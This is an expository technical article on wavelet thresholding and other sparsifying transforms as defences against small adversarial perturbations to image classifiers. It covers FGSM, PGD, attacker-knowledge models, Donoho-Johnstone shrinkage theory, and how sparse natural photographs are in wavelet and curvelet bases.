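# Wavelet and other sparsifying transforms as defences against small adversarial image perturbations

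## Adversarial perturbations, wavelet transforms and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The most studied kind changes nearly every pixel too slightly for a person to notice, so it looks like weak noise. Engineers have removed such noise for decades, and one standard method rewrites the image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, such as wavelets, drops the patterns with small weights and adds up the rest. This works because a few patterns with large weights usually account for most of a photograph. Since 2016 researchers have put denoisers of this kind in front of image classifiers, hoping that they would also remove the adversarial perturbation.

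Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For images that a network classified correctly, they used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. This worked for every network and every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Theorists are still studying how general the weakness is, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent paper on the question.

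*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance ε of some natural image x. The distance is usually measured by the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An l-infinity bound of ε therefore lets the attacker move every pixel value up or down by as much as ε at once. Pixel values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means eight levels in each colour channel, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers instead use the Euclidean (l2) length of the perturbation, which can be as large as ε√N for an image with N pixel values under an l-infinity bound of ε.

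Real attackers have no reason to keep to such a budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails within the budget will almost certainly also fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is above or below some cutoff. Adding a perturbation e changes the total by w_1e_1 + … + w_Ne_N. Since no e_i can exceed ε in size, no term can exceed ε|w_i|, and a term reaches that limit when e_i = ε with the same sign as w_i. The best attack is therefore e = ε·sign(w), or its negative if the attacker wants to push the total down, and it moves the total by

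ε(|w_1| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the average size of a weight is m, this equals εmN. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, N, while the budget, ε, stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

Random noise of the same size changes the total far less. If each e_i has an independent random sign, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is ε‖w‖₂, or εm√N for weights of equal size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has N = 150,528 values, and √N is about 388. So the aligned perturbation moves the total about 388 times as far as a typical random one, though both change every pixel by the same amount. Denoisers designed for random noise may therefore work less well against adversarial perturbations.

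The label flips only when the shift is larger than the gap between the original total and the cutoff, which it often is in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the error rate rose to 99%. That ε would be very large for a photograph, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them afterwards.

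A neural network's loss measures how badly its output fits the true label. Although the network is not linear, its loss is roughly linear for small enough changes to the image: L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·e. This is the same problem as before, with the gradient ∇L(x) in place of w, so it has the same solution, e = ε·sign(∇L(x)). Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it requires only one gradient computation. At the same ε = 0.25, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

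Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t))).

Here α is the step size, and the clipping moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts the attack from a random point inside the budget. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, it uses ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 7 or 20 steps. Testing a defence on FGSM alone tends to overstate its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. One of the paper's networks, trained to resist attack, had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM but only 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

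Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear picture. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) base their theory of denoising on it in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*. Many networks consist of units that switch between linear pieces, and they argue that a small perturbation flips few of these switches, so the network behaves near any given image like a linear classifier with weights specific to that image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay on different linear pieces, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. A single flipped switch is enough to put two images on different pieces, so the finding refutes exact linearity but does not rule out a decent linear approximation. A guarantee proved for linear classifiers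 therefore still needs a separate check on a deep network.

### Orthonormal bases and the Haar transform

An image x with N pixel values is a list of N numbers, and it can also be written as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns. An orthonormal basis is a set of such patterns ψ_1, …, ψ_N, each a list of N numbers, that have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The coefficient of a pattern is the inner product c_k = ψ_k·x, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the pattern and the image. The sum c_1ψ_1 + … + c_Nψ_N gives back the image exactly, and the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixel values. Discarding a coefficient c_k therefore adds exactly c_k² to the squared error, so if only K coefficients can be kept, keeping the K largest in absolute value gives the smallest error.

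The Haar basis is the oldest and simplest wavelet basis. The following example applies it to a row of four pixels with values x = (9, 7, 3, 5).

| What the pattern measures | Pattern | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 24/2 = 12 |
| Left half against right half | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | (16 − 8)/2 = 4 |
| First pixel against second | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Third pixel against fourth | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | −2/√2 ≈ −1.41 |

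The squares of the pixels sum to 164, and so do the squares of the coefficients: 144 + 16 + 2 + 2. Setting the two small coefficients to zero and transforming back gives (8, 8, 4, 4). Every pixel is off by one, and two numbers have done the work of four. The example comes from Stollnitz, DeRose and Salesin (1995), in *Wavelets for Computer Graphics*, who compute it as software does, by averaging neighbouring pixels, recording the differences and repeating the process on the averages. (Their normalised coefficients are half as large, because they treat the row as a function on an interval of length one.)

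One common version of the transform takes averages and differences along an image's rows, then along its columns, and then repeats both steps on the quarter of the results that holds only averages. A Haar wavelet at level j covers a block of 2^j by 2^j pixels and takes the values 2^−j and −2^−j inside it. The finest wavelets, at level 1, compare the left and right halves of a 2-by-2 block, its top and bottom halves, or its two diagonals. A wavelet's coefficient is zero wherever the image is constant across its block.

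Smooth regions of an image are often not flat, though. A sky that brightens gradually towards the horizon leaves a small non-zero Haar coefficient in block after block. Smoother wavelets, such as the longer members of the Daubechies family, of which Haar is the shortest, also give zero on a steady ramp of brightness, and the longest ones do so on more complicated curves. But each of these wavelets covers more pixels and overlaps its neighbours, so a sharp edge affects more coefficients.

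The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses waves of increasing frequency, each spanning the whole block of pixels, so an edge in one corner can change nearly all of the coefficients. In a wavelet basis, the edge changes only the coefficients of the wavelets that overlap it. Wavelets therefore often give a sparser description of signals with abrupt changes, as Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) note in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*.

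JPEG compression limits the problem by working on small blocks. It separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, cuts each channel into 8-by-8 blocks and applies the DCT to each block. It then divides every coefficient by a constant from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. This denoises the image because most of the high-frequency coefficients round to zero. But the rounding also alters the large coefficients, and the table is the same for every image. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, give both as reasons to prefer wavelets.

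### What the attacker knows

The defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the denoiser and f is the classifier. An unaware attacker knows f but not g, and so runs FGSM or PGD against f alone. The denoiser then acts on a perturbation that the attacker did not design to survive it. An adaptive attacker knows both and attacks f(g(x)). Almost every disagreement about whether these defences work stems from differences in which attacker the experimenters assumed, and the names used in the literature make this hard to find out.

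Papers use different terms for what the attacker knows, and sometimes use the same term differently. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish "zero-knowledge", "limited-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" adversaries, where the limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of defence but not its parameters. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but does not know about the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "white-box" for full access to the classifier and the defence, except for random numbers drawn at test time. Prakash and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who can see the classifier's weights, but in a table comparing defences they describe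 attacks made without knowledge of the defence as "black-box".

| Label | Used by | Knows the classifier | Knows the preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | yes | no |
| Gray-box | Guo and colleagues; Shaham and colleagues | yes | no |
| Semi-white-box | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | yes | no |
| White-box | Prakash and colleagues | yes | no |
| White-box | Shaham and colleagues; Gopalakrishnan and colleagues; Athalye and colleagues | yes | yes |
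| Perfect-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | yes | yes |

"Black-box" more often means that the attacker cannot see the classifier either. Shaham and colleagues, for example, computed perturbations on one network and tried them on another. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) argue that results are hard to compare because there is no formal treatment of attacker knowledge.

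Resistance to an attacker who does not know about the defence is weak evidence of security. Cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle since the nineteenth century, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers, accepting a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each image can meet that standard. A fixed wavelet and threshold make a poor secret because there are few enough plausible choices for an attacker to try them one by one. Athalye and Carlini (2018) add in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and look for a way round it.

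Prakash and colleagues' pixel deflection replaces a few random pixels with neighbouring ones and then applies wavelet denoising. Under six standard attacks by attackers unaware of the defence, the classifier still correctly labelled between 81.5% and 98% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. When Athalye and Carlini attacked the defended system itself, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%.

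Guo and colleagues argued that a preprocessing step with no usable derivative, and preferably some randomness, would be hard to attack even for someone who knew how it worked, because FGSM and PGD both need a gradient. Athalye and colleagues responded with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real preprocessing on the forward pass and replaces its derivative with a simple substitute on the backward pass.

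Testing against an unaware attacker is still useful for ruling out defences, since one that fails this test needs no further testing. Carlini and Wagner used the zero-knowledge adversary this way, and later regretted not saying so more plainly after other researchers cited them to justify testing only against that adversary. A successful adaptive attack does not prove that the idea behind a defence is worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen defences, accepts that some versions of their techniques may improve robustness, but argues that anyone who claims this must show it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

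Two questions remain for wavelets and similar transforms. The first is whether images are sparse enough in such a basis that thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero, can remove a perturbation spread over every pixel and leave the picture recognisable. The second is whether the defence still helps once the attacker knows the transform.

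## How wavelet shrinkage removes random noise

In the early 1990s, the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed wavelet shrinkage, which denoises a signal by thresholding its wavelet coefficients. They designed it to recover a signal from measurements with random errors, not to counter an attacker, and described it in *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage* (1994). Donoho then proved in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* (1995) that the method comes close to the best possible result for a very wide range of signals.

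### Transform, threshold, invert

Suppose a camera records x_i + σz_i at pixel i, where x_i is the true brightness, the z_i are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and σ is the noise level. The first step is to compute the wavelet coefficients of the recorded image. Each has the form

y_k = θ_k + noise,

where θ_k is the coefficient of the clean image. The noise part is a weighted sum of the N pixel errors, and the squared weights add up to one because the pattern ψ_k has length one. It is therefore Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whichever pattern it belongs to. The noise parts of different coefficients are also independent, because the patterns are perpendicular. So the change of basis leaves the noise as it was, a similar small amount everywhere, but it gathers most of the picture into a few large coefficients.

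The second step applies a threshold t to each coefficient by one of two rules:

- hard thresholding: y_k if |y_k| > t, otherwise 0
- soft thresholding: sign(y_k)·max(|y_k| − t, 0)

The hard rule leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged, while the soft rule moves them towards zero by t. The third step inverts the transform to get an image back. Software usually doesn't threshold the coarsest coefficients, since they hold local averages of brightness and are rarely small.

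Donoho and Johnstone's universal threshold is

t = σ√(2 ln N).

The threshold t is just high enough to exceed nearly all coefficients that contain only noise. The chance that one Gaussian draw is larger in size than t is slightly below 1/(N√(π ln N)), so the expected number above t among N draws is less than 1/√(π ln N). For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, N is 65,536, t is 4.71σ, and the expected number is below 0.17. If the image were pure noise, there would be about an 85% chance that no coefficient would survive.

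A row of eight pixels can illustrate the whole procedure. Suppose the clean row is (8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2), with one sharp edge, and Gaussian noise with σ = 1 adds (0.6, −1.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5, 0.9, −1.2, 0.2). The recorded row is then (8.6, 6.9, 8.3, 9.4, 7.5, 8.9, 0.8, 2.2). With N = 8, the universal threshold is √(2 ln 8) ≈ 2.04.

| What the Haar pattern measures | Clean | Noisy | Hard | Soft |
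|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness (exempt) | 18.38 | 18.60 | 18.60 | 18.60 |
| Pixels 1–4 against 5–8 | 4.24 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 2.84 |
| Pixels 1–2 against 3–4 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixels 5–6 against 7–8 | 6.00 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 4.66 |
| Pixel 1 against 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 against 4 | 0 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 5 against 6 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 7 against 8 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |

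Inverting the hard-thresholded coefficients gives (8.3, 8.3, 8.3, 8.3, 8.2, 8.2, 1.5, 1.5), and the squared error falls from 6.16 to 0.94. The remaining error is the noise in the three coefficients that were kept. The soft rule gives (7.6, 7.6, 7.6, 7.6, 7.9, 7.9, 3.2, 3.2), with a squared error of 3.81. It removes the same noise but also flattens the edge, reducing the drop from 6 to about 4.7.

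Most of the literature prefers the soft rule, though it seems a poor choice on this row. Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, point out that the hard rule is discontinuous. It sets a coefficient just below the threshold to zero but keeps one just above it at full size, which leaves abrupt blemishes when the noise is strong. The soft rule also works much better with a lower threshold, which later methods use.

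### What the theorems guarantee

Donoho and Johnstone measured their method against an imaginary helper, the oracle, who knows the clean coefficients and may keep or delete each noisy one. Keeping coefficient k costs σ² in expected squared error, and deleting it costs θ_k². The oracle picks the cheaper option each time, for a total of Σ min(θ_k², σ²). No real method has this information. But soft thresholding at the universal threshold satisfies the oracle inequality

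risk ≤ (2 ln N + 1)(σ² + Σ min(θ_k², σ²)),

where the risk is the expected squared error summed over all coefficients. Ignorance of the clean image therefore costs at most a factor of 2 ln N + 1, plus a little for the extra σ².

That factor is about 23 for the 256-by-256 image, and the risk without denoising is Nσ². Suppose that 1% of the clean coefficients are well above the noise and the rest are zero. The inequality then caps the risk at 23% of Nσ². If 5% are well above the noise, the cap is 116%, so the inequality no longer shows that denoising helps. The break-even point is about 4.3%. Actual errors are often far below the cap, but the guarantee depends heavily on sparsity.

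The minimax results concern whole classes of signals, such as all signals of a given smoothness. A denoising method's worst-case error is its average error on the signal in the class that it handles worst, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Donoho proved that soft thresholding comes within a factor of a constant times ln N of the minimax risk for a very broad range of smoothness classes, even when the signal's class is unknown. Earlier methods, such as splines and kernel smoothers, needed tuning to one class or did well over a narrower range. The wider range is due to the wavelet basis, since thresholding Fourier coefficients does not achieve it. The proof extends to images, including those in which each pixel records the average light over a small square, as in a digital camera.

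Shaham and colleagues present soft thresholding as an adversarial defence and describe it as proved "min-max optimal". That is too strong, because Donoho proved it optimal only up to a logarithmic factor.

Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax estimation via wavelet shrinkage*, say that the least favourable signals in some of these classes have sparse wavelet transforms, as do many real objects. A guarantee about these worst-case signals may therefore matter in practice.

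Donoho also proved that, with a probability that tends to one as N grows, the denoised signal is at least as smooth as the clean one, up to a constant. In particular, if the clean signal is zero everywhere, the output is exactly zero too. Methods that minimise squared error alone tend to leave small ripples, and Donoho worried that scientists would read meaning into them, for instance in maps of the cosmic microwave background. He chose the high threshold to avoid these ripples, accepting a somewhat larger squared error. Someone protecting a classifier may prefer a lower threshold, since the fine texture that the high one removes can help to identify an object.

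All of these guarantees hold for the worst-case clean signal, but only on average over the noise. A defence against adversarial perturbations needs a guarantee that also holds for the worst-case noise.

### Thresholds that adapt to the image

The universal threshold depends on the number of pixels and the noise level σ, but not on what the picture contains. The same patch of sky gets a threshold of about 4.1σ as a 64-by-64 image and 5.0σ as part of a 512-by-512 image. Chang and colleagues report that the universal threshold over-smooths images for this reason. SureShrink, which Donoho and Johnstone published in 1995, and BayesShrink, which Chang and colleagues proposed, instead compute a separate threshold for each subband (the coefficients with the same scale and orientation).

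Both need to know σ, and if nobody has measured it they estimate it from the finest diagonal subband. Most clean coefficients there are close to zero, so the subband consists largely of noise. Half of all draws from a Gaussian lie within 0.6745σ of zero, which suggests the estimate

σ̂ = median(|y_k|)/0.6745.

A few edges with very large coefficients hardly change the median, but they would change a standard deviation much more. The median needs plenty of data, however. The four finest coefficients in the eight-pixel example would give an estimate of 1.47 instead of 1, but a 256-by-256 image has 16,384 coefficients in this subband.

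SureShrink looks for the threshold with the lowest risk. The true risk depends on the unknown clean image, but in 1981 the statistician Charles Stein published a way to estimate it from the noisy data alone. For soft thresholding of n coefficients, Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) is

SURE(t) = nσ² − 2σ²·(number of k with |y_k| ≤ t) + Σ min(|y_k|, t)².

The last term measures how much thresholding changes the data, and the first two correct for noise in the data. The estimate drops whenever t reaches the size of another coefficient and rises in between, so a computer only has to try zero and the n values |y_k|. If the seven contrasts in the example are treated as one subband, the minimum is at t = 1.20. Soft thresholding there gives (7.9, 7.9, 7.9, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 2.5, 2.5) and a squared error of 0.62, lower than with either rule at t = 2.04. The low error is partly luck, because the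 noise had pushed both large contrasts away from zero and shrinkage moved them back.

When a subband contains almost nothing but noise, random fluctuations dominate the estimate, and SureShrink switches to the universal threshold. Chang and colleagues found that this switch sometimes made the threshold too large, and that SURE performed very well without it.

BayesShrink starts from a model of photographs. In each subband, a histogram of the coefficients has a tall peak at zero, from smooth regions, and long tails, from edges and textures. Chang and colleagues described this shape with a family of bell-like curves, the generalised Gaussian distributions, and computed the best soft threshold numerically. A simple formula came within 5% of the lowest possible risk for the shapes they tested:

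t = σ²/σ_x,

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the clean coefficients in the subband. With σ = 10, a subband full of strong edges with σ_x = 50 gets a threshold of 2, which barely touches it. A faint subband with σ_x = 5 gets a threshold of 20. The universal threshold for a 512-by-512 image would be 50 in both.

To find σ_x, the method takes the average squared value of the noisy coefficients, σ_y², and subtracts the noise:

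σ_x² = max(σ_y² − σ², 0).

If the result is zero, the subband looks like pure noise and BayesShrink deletes all of it.

Chang and colleagues tested the methods on four standard greyscale photographs with added Gaussian noise, using a smooth Daubechies wavelet and four levels of decomposition. On the two smoother photographs, BayesShrink's mean squared error was within 5% of the best that soft thresholding could achieve with thresholds chosen using the clean image. On the two highly detailed photographs, it was mostly within 6%, but up to 20% worse when the noise was weak. BayesShrink usually beat SureShrink, by up to about 8%. Both methods clearly beat hard thresholding, even with hard thresholds chosen using the clean image. They also beat an adaptive Wiener filter, a classical method that smooths each neighbourhood according to its local variance.

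The same experiments included a compression step, which rounded the surviving coefficients as an image coder would. The result was still much closer to the clean image than the noisy version was when the noise was strong, but with weak noise the rounding could do more damage than the noise itself, especially in detailed photographs. Adversarial budgets are at the weak end. A perturbation of ±8 levels at every pixel has the same total energy as noise with σ = 8, which is weaker than the noise in the examples that Chang and colleagues display (σ = 10 and 20).

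### Noise chosen by an opponent

The theory assumes that the noise is random, is independent of the image, and puts the same expected energy into every coefficient of any orthonormal basis. The third property follows from the first if the pixel errors are uncorrelated and equally strong. Shaham and colleagues used a biorthogonal wavelet instead of an orthonormal one. The patterns that measure its coefficients differ from those that rebuild the image, so the noise is not spread quite evenly across the coefficients. Donoho notes that his results also hold for such wavelets, with different constants.

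FGSM and PGD perturbations violate all three assumptions, so the formulas above are no longer justified. These perturbations are computed from the classifier's gradient at one image, so they are neither random nor independent of that image, and they need not spread evenly over the coefficients. BayesShrink's subtraction σ_y² − σ² is valid only if image and noise are uncorrelated. The median estimate of σ uses only the finest diagonal subband, so a perturbation that avoids this subband leaves the estimate unchanged, and the thresholds elsewhere stay as low as they would be for a clean image.

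Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial perturbations, unlike the noise from replaced pixels, are not mostly high-frequency, but they still expect wavelet denoising to work. They argue that the standard attacks don't account for an image's frequency content, and so probably produce images with unnatural wavelet coefficients that a denoiser can correct. This is plausible if the attacker is unaware of the defence, but an adaptive attacker can take frequency content into account.

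Donoho's paper does contain a theorem about hostile noise. It serves as a stepping stone to the random case. The data are

y_k = θ_k + δu_k, with |u_k| ≤ 1 for every k,

and a "clever opponent" picks the u_k to do as much damage as possible. The defender knows δ and applies soft thresholding with t = δ. If a coefficient survives, then |y_k| > δ, so the opponent cannot have reversed its sign. After shrinkage it lies between zero and θ_k, which means that the error is at most |θ_k|. The error is also at most 2δ, of which the opponent contributes up to δ and the shrinkage another δ. A coefficient that does not survive obeys the same two limits, so the worst total squared error is

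Σ min(θ_k², 4δ²).

No method could do much better than soft thresholding. The opponent can take two clean signals whose coefficients differ by at most 2δ and move both to the point halfway between them. The defender then sees identical data and must be wrong by at least half the distance between the signals in one of the two cases. Donoho used this to show that soft thresholding's worst-case error is within a factor of 4 of the best possible, provided that shrinking a signal's coefficients or changing their signs never takes it out of the class of signals. Soft thresholding is the best of all rules that never make a coefficient larger than its clean value.

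The universal threshold comes from this model. Random Gaussian noise almost never exceeds σ√(2 ln N) in any coefficient, so Donoho treated it as adversarial noise bounded by δ = σ√(2 ln N).

This theorem does not guarantee a defence against l-infinity attacks, because it assumes a limit on each coefficient of the perturbation, whereas an l-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel. An orthonormal wavelet transform preserves the total squared size of a perturbation but not its largest entry. For example, suppose an attacker brightens the left half of a 256-by-256 image by 8 levels and darkens the right half by 8. Every pixel stays within a budget of 8 levels, but the whole perturbation goes into a single Haar coefficient, which changes by 8 × 256 = 2,048. Random noise with σ = 8 typically changes each coefficient by about 8, so the universal threshold of 38 would remove almost all of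 the noise but almost none of the attack.

A defender could restore the guarantee by setting δ = 2,048, the most that any coefficient can move under this budget. But in any image with pixel values from 0 to 255, Haar coefficients cannot exceed 2,040 in magnitude at level 4, and the maximum is lower at finer levels, so this threshold would delete every detail at levels 1 to 4. A separate threshold for each scale would discard less detail, since a fine wavelet covers few pixels and its coefficient cannot move as far.

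Conversely, a perturbation that Donoho's model allows can exceed a pixel budget of the same size. If an opponent moves all four Haar coefficients of a four-pixel row by δ, the first pixel changes by (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/√2)δ ≈ 1.71δ.

Even a valid bound on squared error would not by itself guarantee that the label stays the same. A remaining squared error of r² can shift the score of a linear classifier with weights w by up to r‖w‖₂, and the shift is largest when the error points along w. Donoho's theorems limit the size of the error but not its direction, which an attacker will try to align with w.

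## How sparse photographs are in a fixed basis

Photographs are almost never exactly sparse in a wavelet basis, because noise and texture make nearly every coefficient nonzero, but most of the coefficients are small. Keeping only the largest 5% reproduces a smooth portrait with a typical error of about 5 grey levels out of 255, and a close-up of fur with an error of about 17. Even a reconstruction that looks perfect to a person may have lost details that a classifier uses.

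### The 1/f² spectrum

An image is also a sum of waves, each with a frequency f, measured in cycles across the image. The power spectrum is the average squared amplitude of the waves at each frequency. In ordinary photographs of varied scenes, it falls roughly as 1/f². *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces this observation to two papers from 1987, one by the vision scientist David Field.

The rule is very stable. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to −2 for patches from a standard collection of photographs, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches of a single photograph of savanna in Botswana. The physicist Daniel Ruderman fitted the form 1/f^(2−η) and found η = 0.19. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation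 Functions* (2025) recounts that turning every grey pixel either black or white only moved η to 0.20. Ruderman's explanation was that images are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

The number of waves between frequencies f and 2f grows as f². If each wave's energy falls as 1/f², every doubling of frequency contains about the same total energy. A wavelet level covers roughly one doubling, and a 512-by-512 image has nine levels. The finest level contains three quarters of the coefficients but only about a ninth of the energy, not counting the average brightness.

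That alone would not make thresholding work well. Deleting the three finest levels leaves 1.6% of the coefficients and about two thirds of the energy. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the typical error is then about 29 grey levels, and the picture is very blurry. A denoiser does much better when it can pick out the few large coefficients at every level.

### Heavy tails

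Filtered random noise can have the same 1/f² spectrum as a photograph, but it looks like clouds and has no edges. The noise's wavelet coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution within each level, whereas most of a photograph's coefficients are near zero and a few are very large.

Kurtosis is a common measure of such heavy tails. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. In *Pattern theory*, the mathematician David Mumford requires any theory of images to give a kurtosis above 3 for every filter with zero mean, which includes wavelets.

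A simple heavy-tailed model is the Laplace distribution, with density ½e^(−|x|) and a kurtosis of 6. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, worked out how much energy its largest values hold. In a long list of independent draws, the largest fraction κ accounts for a share of

κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½(ln(1/κ))²).

The table compares this with the same calculation for a Gaussian.

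| Coefficients kept | Energy kept, Gaussian | Energy kept, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 16% |
| 5% | 28% | 42% |
| 10% | 44% | 60% |

Even the Laplace figures are poor, and Gribonval and colleagues conclude that such a list has no good sparse approximation. Photographs do better because their coefficients are not independent draws from one distribution. Coefficients are larger on average at coarse levels, as the spectrum implies, and the large coefficients at fine levels cluster along edges. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014) reports that the share of important coefficients falls very rapidly from coarse levels to fine ones, which have the most coefficients.

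### Compressible images and the cost of an edge

A signal is exactly K-sparse if at most K of its N coefficients are non-zero. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) uses the word "compressible" for a weaker property: the coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest, shrink as a power law. If the k-th largest is at most C/k^a, with a > ½, then keeping the K largest leaves a squared error of at most

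C²K^(1−2a)/(2a − 1).

For a = 1 this is C²/K, so ten times as many coefficients give a tenth of the squared error.

Edges produce this behaviour. In a picture of two smooth regions separated by a curved boundary, each finer wavelet level has about twice as many wavelets along the boundary, with coefficients about half as large. The k-th largest coefficient is therefore proportional to 1/k, and the squared error from keeping the K largest is proportional to 1/K. Jacques, Duval and colleagues (2011), in *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations, Intertwining Spatial, Directional and Frequency Selectivity*, point out that a smoother boundary does not improve this rate. Wavelets have a fixed ratio of height to width, so they cover a smooth curve with a row of small squares, just as they would a ragged one.

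The Fourier basis is worse. Keeping the K lowest frequencies blurs the boundary over a width proportional to 1/√K, so the squared error falls only as 1/√K. Keeping the K waves with the largest coefficients instead does not improve this rate for a curved boundary.

Curvelets, which Emmanuel Candès and David Donoho developed for this problem, are thin, needle-shaped functions whose width is roughly the square of their length. A few long needles can follow a smooth curve that would need many small squares. In 2004 Candès and Donoho proposed a formal model, the "cartoon-like" image, which *Shearlet approximation of functions with discontinuous derivatives* (2015) defines as the sum of two twice-differentiable functions, one of them cut off along a closed curve of bounded curvature. No system can beat a rate of 1/K² for this class. *Sparsity Equivalence of Anisotropic Decompositions* (2011) notes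 that shearlets, a related family, and the original curvelets both come within a factor of (log K)³ of this rate.

| Patterns | Squared error on cartoon-like images | Extra coefficients for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves | K^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Wavelets | K^(−1) | 10 times as many |
| Curvelets | K^(−2), up to a logarithmic factor | about 3 times as many |

These rates omit the constants, which matter at realistic sizes. There are also more curvelets than pixels, so they are not an orthonormal basis, and keeping the largest coefficients does not guarantee the smallest error. Real pictures are not cartoons, either. Jacques and colleagues describe a continuum from a drawing of Yogi Bear to a fingerprint.

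### Measured errors

*A Parametric Family of Polynomial Wavelets for Signal and Image Processing* (2025) reports measurements on three standard 512-by-512 test pictures. Lena is a portrait, Peppers shows smooth vegetables, and Baboon is a mandrill's face, much of it fur. The experiment kept the largest coefficients in several bases, including a short orthonormal Daubechies wavelet basis. The figures below are for the Daubechies wavelet, converted from the published peak signal-to-noise ratios to root-mean-square errors in grey levels.

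| Coefficients kept | Lena | Peppers | Baboon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.3 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 21.2 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 5.3 | 17.1 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, the largest 1%, 5% and 10% of Lena's coefficients hold about 95%, 99% and 99.5% of the energy, again excluding the average brightness. For Baboon the shares are about 78%, 88% and 93%.

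The cartoon theory predicts that keeping 10% of the coefficients instead of 1% divides the squared error by ten. This is surprisingly close for Lena, whose error falls by a factor of 9.8, and Peppers, whose error falls by a factor of 8.8. Baboon's falls by a factor of only 3.2, since fur has edges nearly everywhere. A defender can compare the errors in the table with the size of the perturbation to be removed. For a perturbation of ±8 grey levels, keeping 2% of the coefficients does about as much damage to Lena as the perturbation does, while Baboon needs almost 25% to bring the damage down to that size.

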